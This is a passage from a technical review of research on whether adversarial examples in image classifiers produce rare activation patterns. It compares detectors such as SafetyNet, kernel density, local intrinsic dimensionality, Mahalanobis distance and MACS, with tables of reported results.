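where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For 60 units, this gives the following counts.

| Input features | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,831 |
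| 10 | about 93 billion |
| 60 or more | 2⁶⁰, about 1.2 quintillion |

In a deeper network, a later unit's switching surface bends wherever it meets an earlier unit's surface. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick showed that typical networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. For a network of N units whose random weights meet certain conditions, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n! when N is at least the input dimension n. The constant T depends on the sizes of the network's gradients and on how spread out its biases are.

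They also counted regions during training on MNIST, in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of units, which gives 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 units. It changed little over 20 passes through the data, although training can in principle create many more regions.

These numbers are small compared with the maximum but still large. MNIST images have 784 features, so a single layer of 100 units in general position produces all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns somewhere in input space, while the training set has only 60,000 images. Most of these patterns probably belong to inputs that look nothing like digits. As with leaf combinations, the count alone does not measure how often natural inputs have patterns unseen in training.

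### Unseen patterns are normal

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measured how often natural inputs share an activation pattern. If n inputs fall into m regions, their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n. This ratio was almost zero for several kinds of network trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so nearly every image was alone in its region. If the ratio is 1%, at most 2% of the images share a region with another image, because each region containing k images adds k − 1 to n − m.

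In a deep ReLU network, a new natural image will usually have an activation pattern that no training image produced. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) report in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* that test inputs "overwhelmingly induce unseen activation patterns". If 99% of natural inputs and all adversarial examples had unseen patterns, a detector that flagged unseen patterns as adversarial would have an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

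Even a pattern that training did produce is little guarantee of a correct prediction. Ji and colleagues consider the error rate that a network should have within a single region. With probability above 1 − δ, it is at most

observed error rate in the region + √(log(2/δ) / 2Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of training inputs in the region. The bound is infinite when the region has none. When it has one and δ is 0.05, the added term is 1.36, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take 185 training inputs in the same region, but nearly all regions have at most one.

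Unfamiliar inputs can also have fewer distinct patterns than familiar ones. When He, Lei and colleagues fed random inputs to small networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8, so each occupied region held at least five inputs on average. They attribute this to larger regions far from the data, and found that regions around natural images become smaller during training. The random inputs were also unusually faint, since they came from a ball of radius 1, while a typical MNIST digit on the same pixel scale has a length of about 9. At that scale, a unit's bias often determines whether it is on, so the patterns would vary little in any case.

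### Distance from familiar patterns

Different inputs almost never produce identical activation patterns, but their patterns can still be similar. He, Lei and colleagues classified MNIST images by their patterns alone, giving each image the label of the training images with the nearest patterns. Accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5% for five convolutional networks. In a network with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, patterns from later layers repeated more often and separated the classes better than patterns from the first layer. Later layers therefore seem more promising for finding unusual patterns.

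Ji and colleagues turned distance into a measure of density. A training input whose pattern is at Hamming distance h from that of the new input counts as

exp(−h² / 2ρ²)

where ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. With ρ = 10, a training pattern that differs in 10 units counts as 0.61 of a match and one that differs in 30 counts as 0.01. Their unreliability score is high when few training patterns are nearby, or when the network made errors on those that are. They tuned ρ on validation images and used only the last ReLU layer.

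The table gives the AUC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, alongside the AUC for entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its predicted probability over the classes. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of other classes of objects, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Inputs to be detected | VGG16, patterns | VGG16, entropy | ResNet50, patterns | ResNet50, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
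| Misclassified CIFAR-10 test images | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SVHN images | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The top row fits the causal claim, which implies that rare states accompany natural errors too. But entropy predicts those errors equally well. An ambiguous photograph may produce both an unusual pattern and an uncertain prediction without the pattern causing the error. The score also includes the error rate on nearby training inputs, so it does not measure rarity alone.

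Unfamiliar images can get low unreliability scores when they resemble a known class. Among CIFAR-100 images, those of vehicles and mammals tended to score lowest, because CIFAR-10 consists mostly of these. An adversarial example might escape detection for the same reason if its late-layer activations resembled those of an ordinary member of the wrong class.

### Lu and colleagues' hypothesis

In 2017, Lu and colleagues hypothesised that attacks work by producing unfamiliar activation patterns in these late layers. They predicted that a detector could recognise adversarial examples by their patterns, would also work on attacks it had not been trained on, and would be hard for attackers to evade. They also used the hypothesis to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, arguing that an input that produces an unfamiliar pattern in one network tends to do so in others.

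They used what they called p-domains to explain why unfamiliar patterns would mislead the network. A p-domain is a group of linear regions that contains few or no training inputs and that natural inputs very rarely fall in. Some unit's output is large inside the p-domain but small outside it. Training barely constrains the output there, because errors in the p-domain add almost nothing to the training loss. An attacker who moves an input into the p-domain can use the large output to change the prediction.

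They showed that a ReLU network can represent such a region by constructing a "bar function". For a single feature x, it is

φ(x) = [R(x − s + ε) − 2R(x − s) + R(x − s − ε)] / ε

Here R is the ReLU function, s is the centre of the bar, and ε is the distance from the centre to either edge. With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the function is as follows.

| x | Sum in the brackets | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
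| 0.50 | 0.01 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| 0.505 | 0.015 − 0.010 + 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.52 | 0.03 − 0.04 + 0.01 | 0 |

The three units switch on at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. All three are off for natural inputs below 0.49 and on for those above 0.51. The bar is nonzero only when just one or two units are on, which never happens in training if no training input lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

A bar can also depend on k features at once:

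b(x) = R(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ − k + 1)

Each φ is at most 1, so b is positive only when all the features are close to their centres. With three features at 0.502, each φ is 0.8 and b is 0.4. With three features at 0.505, b is zero.

### Why test accuracy would not reveal them

Suppose that three features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The share of natural inputs inside a three-feature bar with ε = 0.01 is then (2ε)³/3!, or about 1.3 in a million. A test set of 10,000 inputs would contain 0.013 of them on average, so errors inside the bar would barely affect measured accuracy. The bar is a concrete example of the improbable pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013.

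A single bar makes few inputs vulnerable, however. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.03 can reach the centre only from inputs whose three features all lie between 0.47 and 0.53, about one input in 4,600. Putting a bar within reach of every input would take a grid of 17 centres per feature, or 4,913 bars, and about 0.7% of natural inputs would then fall inside one. With ten features instead of three, that share falls below one in a hundred billion, but the number of bars rises to about two trillion, too many for any network to devote a separate unit to each. If p-domains are common enough to explain adversarial examples, they must arise from combinations of units.

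Lu and colleagues argued that trained networks contain p-domains but did not measure whether they do. They expected the number of linear regions to grow exponentially with the number of input features, leaving most regions without data. They thought weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would be too weak to reduce the outputs in these regions to zero. Large outputs could remain there if training steps overshoot, and multiplying the weights of several layers could make these outputs even larger.

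Hanin and Rolnick give some indirect evidence against this picture. They argue that a network gets very many regions only if typical units switch on and off repeatedly, which requires large or carefully coordinated gradients and appears difficult to learn. Their region counts on MNIST showed no sign of this. But the networks were small, and a count in a few planes could easily miss narrow bars, where the output rises and falls again over a short distance.

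The bar function also doesn't match the expectation behind the detector. Lu and colleagues expected an input to cross many boundaries on its way into a p-domain, leaving it with an unusual activation pattern. In the three-feature bar, moving each feature from 0.48 to 0.498 switches on one first-layer unit per feature and then the bar's own unit, so only four units out of perhaps thousands change. The resulting pattern is unseen, but it is very close to a familiar one by Hamming distance.

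### SafetyNet's detection results

SafetyNet combines a classifier with a detector that compares late-layer codes. The codes record either whether each unit is above a threshold or which of four levels its activation falls into. The detector is a support vector machine that computes

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

where c is the new input's code, the cᵢ are stored codes, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on whether code cᵢ came from a natural or an adversarial input. For on-off codes, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is simply the Hamming distance. The detector therefore relies on distance from known patterns instead of asking whether a pattern is new.

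Lu and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on VGG19 for ImageNet, using FGSM, two iterative gradient attacks and DeepFool. When tested on the same attack it was trained on, it did about as well as an earlier detector that read the continuous activations. When tested on other attacks, it did better than the earlier one. They believed that reducing activations to coarse codes removes details specific to one attack. This fits their prediction that different attacks produce similar unusual patterns.

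They also found that adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong label tend to have more abnormal patterns and are easier to detect. DeepFool's examples are harder to detect because they are only barely misclassified, so they added a rule that rejects uncertain predictions. The rule rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the most likely class's probability on CIFAR-10, or more than half on ImageNet. It wrongly rejected about 7% of natural images on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet.

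The table gives the percentage of informed attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, which used four-level codes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, detector only | CIFAR-10, with confidence rule | ImageNet, detector only | ImageNet, with confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| ℓ2 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| FGSM | 6.9 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepFool | 22.0 | 8.3 | 45.3 | 2.3 |

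On CIFAR-10, these informed attacks reached an average confidence of 69% to 75%, compared with 95% for natural images. The attacker seems to face a trade-off between causing a confident error and keeping an ordinary activation pattern. Perturbation size could explain this trade-off, since pushing an image further past the decision boundary takes a larger change, which switches more units.

The low success rates may reflect a difficult search rather than a shortage of undetected adversarial examples. When σ is small, the detector has almost no gradient for an attacker to follow, which Lu and colleagues describe as a form of gradient obfuscation. They smoothed the detector to make a search possible, but conceded that the smoothed version can be a poor approximation.

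Another result from Lu and colleagues weakens the causal claim. They attacked their classifier of real and fake scenes with perturbations made for a different network. Under one set, made with FGSM, the classifier alone mistook only 2.8% of the real scenes for fakes. Yet the detector flagged 44.1% of the real scenes even though the classifier still labelled them correctly, up from 9.4% without an attack. They remark that attacks tend to distort activation patterns even when the label stays the same. The patterns the detector flags can thus come from the perturbation itself without causing an error.

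### Bit vectors in ResNet-50

Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, examined on-off patterns throughout a network instead of only in its late layers. They recorded the patterns in all 17 ReLU layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about 6.3 million units, for 50,000 validation images, FGSM versions of those images, and DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images that transfer between networks.

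For each unit, they calculated the share of natural images and the share of adversarial images that switched it on. No unit separated the two groups perfectly, and the two shares differed by at most about 60 percentage points. They kept units that were on for more than a chosen share of one group and off for more than the same share of the other. The selected units then voted on whether each new image was natural or adversarial. The vote classified 89.8% of held-out test images correctly for FGSM and 90.8% for DAmageNet. With FGSM, five units were enough for 83% accuracy on validation images.

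These results show that natural and adversarial images switch on different units, but not that the adversarial patterns are rare, because Jamil and colleagues used adversarial images to choose the units. A detector built the same way could probably distinguish blurred photographs from sharp ones. Jamil and colleagues list as an open question whether their method detects adversarial images specifically or any images unlike the training data.

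The locations of the selected units also fit poorly with Lu and colleagues' emphasis on late layers. More of the units came from the second layer than from any other, partly because early layers contain far more units than late ones. Early layers respond to fine texture, and FGSM adds a fine texture to the whole image, so the vote may be detecting the perturbation more than anything that misleads the final layers.

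### The shape of the decision region

A decision region is a part of input space where the predicted class stays the same, and it usually contains many linear regions. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the decision regions around natural and adversarial images. They moved away from each image in random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST) and recorded how far the prediction held and which class came next.

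Around adversarial examples that had only just crossed the decision boundary, a small step in most directions led back to the original class. This is consistent with the narrow pockets that p-domains suggest, but it is also expected because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. A defence called region classification uses this narrowness by taking a majority vote over the predicted classes of random points near the input. It restored the correct label for 95% of these examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

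He, Li and Song then designed OptMargin, an attack that looks for an image that stays misclassified at 20 nearby points. With normally trained networks, region classification correctly classified only 1% of OptMargin's MNIST examples and 5% of its CIFAR-10 examples. Attackers can therefore find wider misclassified areas, using perturbations about twice as large as the basic attack's on MNIST and 1.4 times as large on CIFAR-10.

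Even so, the boundaries around OptMargin examples differed from those around natural images. A small neural network given the measured distances and neighbouring classes recognised OptMargin examples with at least 90.4% accuracy on MNIST, whatever the mix of natural and adversarial inputs. But when trained on examples from the basic attack, it missed 74% of the OptMargin examples for the normally trained MNIST network. FGSM examples were harder to detect. Even after training on that attack, the detector missed 33% of them on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 20% of natural images. In a small test on ImageNet, these rates were 41% and 39%, not much better than guessing.

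Adversarial examples just past the decision boundary are the easiest to recognise by the surrounding decision region, but the hardest for SafetyNet to recognise by their activation patterns. The surrounding region mainly reflects how secure the wrong prediction is, much as ambiguity does for tree ensembles. An FGSM example with ordinary-looking boundaries around it could therefore still have a rare activation pattern, but the experiments do not test this.

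### Tests from 2026

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) applies activation patterns to inputs that differ from the training data but were not produced by an attack. It clusters training inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns. The paper warns that a network can give similar patterns to inputs that are far apart, an effect known as space folding. This helps the network ignore irrelevant differences between inputs, but it can also give an unfamiliar input a pattern similar to those of training inputs.

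In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) found something similar using on-off records of connections instead of units. They marked a connection as significant for an input when its contribution was large compared with the total input to the unit it feeds, and estimated how often each connection was significant for each class. In an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between classes, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.365. It was only 0.064 for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other stylised versions of the same classes.

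The stylised images also stayed close to the records of the corresponding ordinary classes. Khaitan and Banerjee conclude that unfamiliar inputs often fall in regions near the learned ones, and that detecting them reliably may require changing how the network learns. Rare inputs therefore need not produce rare patterns, even in large image models. Adversarial examples could differ, because an attacker searches for a change that the network responds to strongly.

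*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests adversarial examples more directly, using attribution scores and a nearest-neighbour comparison instead of on-off patterns. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.98 against PGD and 0.97 against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. It was 0.88 against FGSM and 0.89 against Square, which needs only the network's outputs. These results support the correlation claim for a broader kind of internal behaviour and for newer attacks than those used to test SafetyNet. Attacks that optimise harder against the network were easier to detect, as Lu and colleagues had found with high-confidence examples. Like the tree experiments with standard attacks, the paper does not establish what an attacker could achieve by also optimising against the detector.

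## Detection by the density of hidden activations

An activation pattern records which units are on but not how strongly they respond. Another family of detectors uses the sizes of the activations and measures how well they match those from training inputs. The best-known date from 2017 and 2018, and their published results are often good. However, several were trained on adversarial examples, so their results are weaker evidence that adversarial examples have rare internal states.

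### The common procedure

Most of these detectors follow the same four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and store the activations of one or more layers as the reference set.
2. Fit a description of the stored activations, such as a density or a mean and covariance for each class.
3. Run a new input through the network and score how poorly its activations fit that description.
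4. Choose a threshold that most natural inputs stay below, for example 95% of them, and reject any input that scores above it.

None of these steps needs an adversarial example, so a detector built this way would test the correlation claim directly. But researchers have to choose a layer, a number of neighbours or a way of combining layers, and they have often used adversarial examples to do so. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a common division between supervised detectors, which use adversarial examples in training, and unsupervised detectors, which use only normal data.

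### Kernel density and the predicted class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated the density of training inputs around a new input x with the formula

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ that belong to the class the network predicts for x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training input's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training input at distance 1 adds 0.37 and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. If σ is very small, the estimated density falls to nearly zero between training inputs, and if it is very large, the estimate smooths over the differences between dense and sparse regions.

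The group chose the last hidden layer because they expected deeper layers to simplify the tangled manifolds of input space. Like the OC-score, the formula uses only training inputs from the predicted class, because an attack can leave an input's activations close to those of its original class. Suppose the activations of an attacked cat photograph are at distance 1 from those of 100 training cats and distance 3 from those of 100 training dogs, and the network labels the photograph a dog. With σ = 1, its density is about 37 if all training inputs count, but only 0.01 if only the dogs count.

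Feinman and colleagues tracked these densities for a few images of handwritten digits through the steps of an attack, the basic iterative method (BIM). The density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, usually crossing near the step at which the prediction changed. The researchers expected an adversarial example to move towards the wrong class's manifold without reaching it, and recognised that density would detect it poorly if it came very close.

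The table gives the percentage of adversarial images with a lower density than the original image, and the percentage with a lower density than a copy of the original with random noise added. The noise matched the attack in size or in the number of pixels changed. If attacks had no effect on density, the percentages would all be about 50%. JSMA is an attack that changes a few influential pixels.

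| Attack | MNIST, lower than original | MNIST, lower than noisy copy | CIFAR-10, lower than original | CIFAR-10, lower than noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 98.0 | 98.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| BIM, continued well past it | 90.5 | 86.7 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| JSMA | 98.5 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.4 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |

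The comparison with noise shows that perturbation size alone does not explain the attacks' effects. The noise lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 97.2% on MNIST and from 82.6% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10, and it usually left the density higher than an attack of similar size did.

However, using the predicted class creates the same problem here as in the OC-score. Most noisy images keep their correct label, so the formula compares them with their own class, but it compares every adversarial image with the wrong class. Misclassified noisy images would be a fairer comparison.

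The percentages also overstate how well density would work as a detector, because a detector doesn't have the original image for comparison. It has to separate adversarial images from unrelated natural ones, whose densities vary widely. In the table, 95.6% of FGSM images had a lower density than their originals, but in a later study with a similar digit classifier, density had an AUC of only 0.78 against a one-step gradient attack.

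Feinman and colleagues added a second score, dropout uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on each input with random units switched off, and measured how much the predictions varied. A logistic regression combined this score with the density, and its AUC over all attacks was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. They described their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". The density score alone needs no training on adversarial examples, but they trained the logistic regression on examples from the same attacks they used to test it.

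### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density misses some adversarial examples. Their example was a normal point and an adversarial point that had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density, but whose neighbours were spread out differently.

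Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a line evenly, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it multiplies the number by four, and in m dimensions by 2ᵐ. Ma and colleagues estimated m from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

For example, suppose one input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has four at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The average distance is 2.5 for both, but the estimated local dimensions are 1.7 and 8.5. The second input has no close neighbours but several at nearly the same distance, which is typical of a point in a high-dimensional space.

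Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel, and so move an input in many more directions than natural images vary in. They also expected the neighbours of an adversarial example to come from several classes. A state can have an ordinary density and an unusual LID, so LID is a broader measure of unusual activations than density.

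Their detector compares each new image with a random batch of 100 normal images from any class, so it does not use the predicted class. It estimates LID in every layer and combines the estimates with logistic regression. The group trained the detector to separate adversarial images from a mixture of natural images and noisy images perturbed by the same amount. The table compares its AUC with that of kernel density. FGM is a one-step gradient attack like FGSM.

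| Attack | MNIST, density | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, density | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

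LID did better throughout, although part of its lead may come from using many layers, if the density was computed from only the last hidden layer. When trained only on FGM examples from CIFAR-10, the LID detector also detected the other four attacks, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.93. This suggests that different attacks affect the activations in similar ways.

It is less clear that the detector relies on hidden activations. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID from a single layer began to separate Carlini–Wagner examples from other images only in the dense layers near the output, and separated them best in the softmax layer, which holds the predicted probabilities. The network often gives two classes similar probabilities when an adversarial example is just past the decision boundary, so an unusual LID in the softmax layer may only reflect an uncertain prediction. Uncertainty cannot explain all the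 results, though, because the detector also recognised almost every example from the 50-step attack, which usually makes the network assign a high probability to the wrong class.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples of different confidence levels and with examples transferred from a different network. They reported limitations in both settings and found LID ineffective on the transferred examples. If a transferred example misleads the network without having a higher LID, high LID is not necessary for an error. The result also conflicts with the idea that adversarial examples transfer because they produce unfamiliar states in many networks, at least when unfamiliarity is measured by LID.

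### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID compare a new input with individual training inputs. Lee and colleagues instead summarised each class by its average activations in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). For layer activations f(x), a class average μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

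D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences along directions in which activations vary little. The layer's score is −D_c(x) for the closest class, which may differ from the predicted class.

For example, suppose a layer has two units. Their average activations are (10, 3) for dogs and (2, 3) for cats. Within each class, the first unit has a variance of 4 and the second 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated. The table compares a natural photograph of a dog with an adversarial image that the network labels a dog.

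| | Activations | Straight-line distance to dog average | D for dogs | D for cats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (7, 3.1) | 3.0 | 3²/4 + 0.1²/0.04 = 2.5 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Adversarial | (9, 4) | 1.4 | 1²/4 + 1²/0.04 = 25.25 | 37.25 | −25.25 |

The adversarial image is closer to the dog average in a straight line, but its second unit is five standard deviations from that average. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, a fraction e^(−D/2) of dogs are further than D from their average. A threshold of D = 6 would therefore reject about 5% of natural dogs. Only about three dogs in a million would be as far away as the adversarial image.

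In real networks the covariance matrix often has no inverse, because activations do not vary in some directions. According to *Igeood* (2022), the method then uses a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions a weight of zero. A detector meant to find rare states therefore misses changes in those directions, even though such changes never occurred in training. Suppose the second unit had an activation of exactly 3 for every training input. That unit would then have no effect on the distance, so the adversarial image would have a distance of 0.25 and look more typical than the natural photograph.

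Lee and colleagues also changed each input slightly to bring its activations closer to the nearest class, then computed the score again. They computed a score for every layer and used logistic regression to weight the layers. Fitting the regression requires examples of what it should detect, such as adversarial images.

The closest-class rule partly avoids the problem with the predicted class, because an adversarial image whose activations still resemble those of its original class can match that class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) went further with a score that ignores class labels. This score detected adversarial examples from FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack as well as the original method did, and a version trained only on FGSM also worked well on the other attacks. Comparison with the wrong class therefore cannot fully explain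 the success of activation-based detectors. Some adversarial activations seem to be unusual among those of all classes, as the correlation claim requires.

### Nearest neighbours across layers

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds, for each layer, the training inputs whose activations are closest to those of the new input and checks their labels. If the network has good support for calling an image a dog, most of the neighbours in every layer should be labelled as dogs.

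The method turns this agreement into a score called credibility. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that the method counts an input's neighbours from classes other than the majority. The credibility is the fraction of calibration inputs, which are natural inputs held out from training, that have at least as many such neighbours. Suppose the method examines ten neighbours in each of three layers. An adversarial cat that the network labels a dog might have eight cats nearby in the early layer, four in the middle one and one in the last, with dogs making up the rest. Dogs are then the majority, with 17 of the 30 neighbours, and the other 13 disagree. If only 12 of 1,000 calibration images have at least 13 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.012.

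This calibration needs no adversarial examples, which makes the method a cleaner test than a trained detector. However, credibility measures how well the neighbours' labels agree, not how rare the activations are. An input far from all training data has full credibility if its nearest neighbours share one label, while an input in a crowded region where two classes overlap can have low credibility. Low credibility for adversarial examples would show that different layers support different classes, which could happen without rare activations.

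### Where adversarial examples entered the detectors

The four methods relied on adversarial examples to different extents.

| Method | What it compares | Use of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Distances to training inputs of the predicted class | None in the score itself, but Feinman and colleagues trained the combined detector on them, and Ma and colleagues used them to tune the bandwidth |
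| LID | Spacing of the nearest normal inputs from any class | To train the logistic regression and choose the number of neighbours |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the closest class average | To weight the layers |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Labels of the nearest training inputs | None in the calibration |

The choice of a bandwidth or a number of neighbours is a minor concern, because it changes how the detector measures unusualness but not whether it treats unusual states as suspicious. Training the detector to combine layers is more of a problem, because logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, so that unusually typical activations in that layer count as a sign of attack. A high AUC then shows that natural and adversarial activations differ consistently, but not that the adversarial ones are rarer. Success on attacks absent from training shows that the difference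 is general, but not whether the adversarial activations are rarer or more typical.

### A multi-layer score without adversarial training examples

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison between detectors that learned from attacks and detectors that did not. It introduced a detector called MACS, which was fitted only to normal training images. For each chosen layer, MACS compresses the activations into a shorter vector, assigns that vector to clusters found in the training data, and uses the labels in those clusters to estimate how likely each class is. The estimates from all chosen layers form a table of classes by layers. The score is the cosine similarity between this table and the average table for training images that the network confidently and correctly assigned to the same predicted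 class.

Capelli and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to test VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides images into patches. They kept only attacks that changed a correct prediction. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks produced low-confidence errors, while BIM and PGD produced high-confidence ones. The table gives the AUC of each detector, including three versions of the Mahalanobis method.

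| Detector | VGG16, Carlini–Wagner / DeepFool | VGG16, BIM / PGD | ViT-B/16, Carlini–Wagner / DeepFool | ViT-B/16, BIM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| MACS | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer, no attacks in training | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
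| Mahalanobis, many layers, trained on the other attacks | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, trained on the same attack | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.98 |

The results resemble those for tree ensembles. The network's confidence is enough to detect low-confidence attacks but is almost useless against high-confidence ones, while MACS detects both. Hidden activations therefore contain information about attacks that the final probabilities lack.

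The single-layer Mahalanobis score is the most direct test of rarity in the table, because it was not trained on attacks and does not depend on the predicted class. On VGG16, its performance was close to chance or below for all four attacks, so the adversarial activations in the tested layer were about as close to a class average as natural ones. The same score worked fairly well on ViT-B/16. Whether known attacks produce rare activations therefore depends on the network, even with the same measure and images.

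The multi-layer versions did better on VGG16, but they both used more layers and learned from adversarial examples, so it is unclear which helped. MACS uses many layers without training on adversarial examples. But like the OC-score, it compares each input with the predicted class, so a low score may mean only that an altered image of a cat still resembles a cat in some layers.

Feature squeezing applies simple filters to an image and measures how much the network's output changes, without using hidden activations. On VGG16, it outperformed MACS against three of the four attacks, with AUCs of 0.89 for BIM, 0.97 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.91 for PGD. On ViT-B/16, MACS was better against BIM, DeepFool and PGD.

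### Activations during natural errors

If the causal claim is right, natural errors should also involve rare states. Capelli and colleagues also tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. MACS had an AUC of 0.83 on VGG16 and 0.87 on ViT-B/16, slightly below the highest predicted probability, at 0.87 and 0.90. The single-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.46 on VGG16 and 0.72 on ViT-B/16. Natural errors therefore tend to occur when layers are inconsistent with the prediction, but on VGG16 they were not associated with late-layer activations far from every class average. This is evidence against the causal claim for that network and that measure of rarity.

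Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, looked for signs of natural errors in how activations change from layer to layer. The detector records activations at five points in a ResNet-50 and summarises each recording as a signal, using its frequencies, wavelets (which describe variation at several scales) and simple statistics such as the variance. A small recurrent network processes the five summaries in order and predicts whether the classifier is wrong. Training began with natural errors and later added shifted and adversarial images, but the test used only natural errors from CIFAR-10.

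Three training runs that differed only in their random seed had AUCs of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, with an average of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The run with an AUC of 0.50 learned nothing useful. With so few runs, the average is a poor predictor of what another run would achieve.

Arunan had predicted that frequency would change more between layers for errors than for correct predictions. The paper calls this change spectral drift. Drift was only 1.9% higher for errors. The effect size of 0.16 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 if drift is normally distributed in both groups. Removing the frequency summary from the detector raised the AUC in one run from 0.91 to 0.96, so frequency may contribute nothing to the detector's success.

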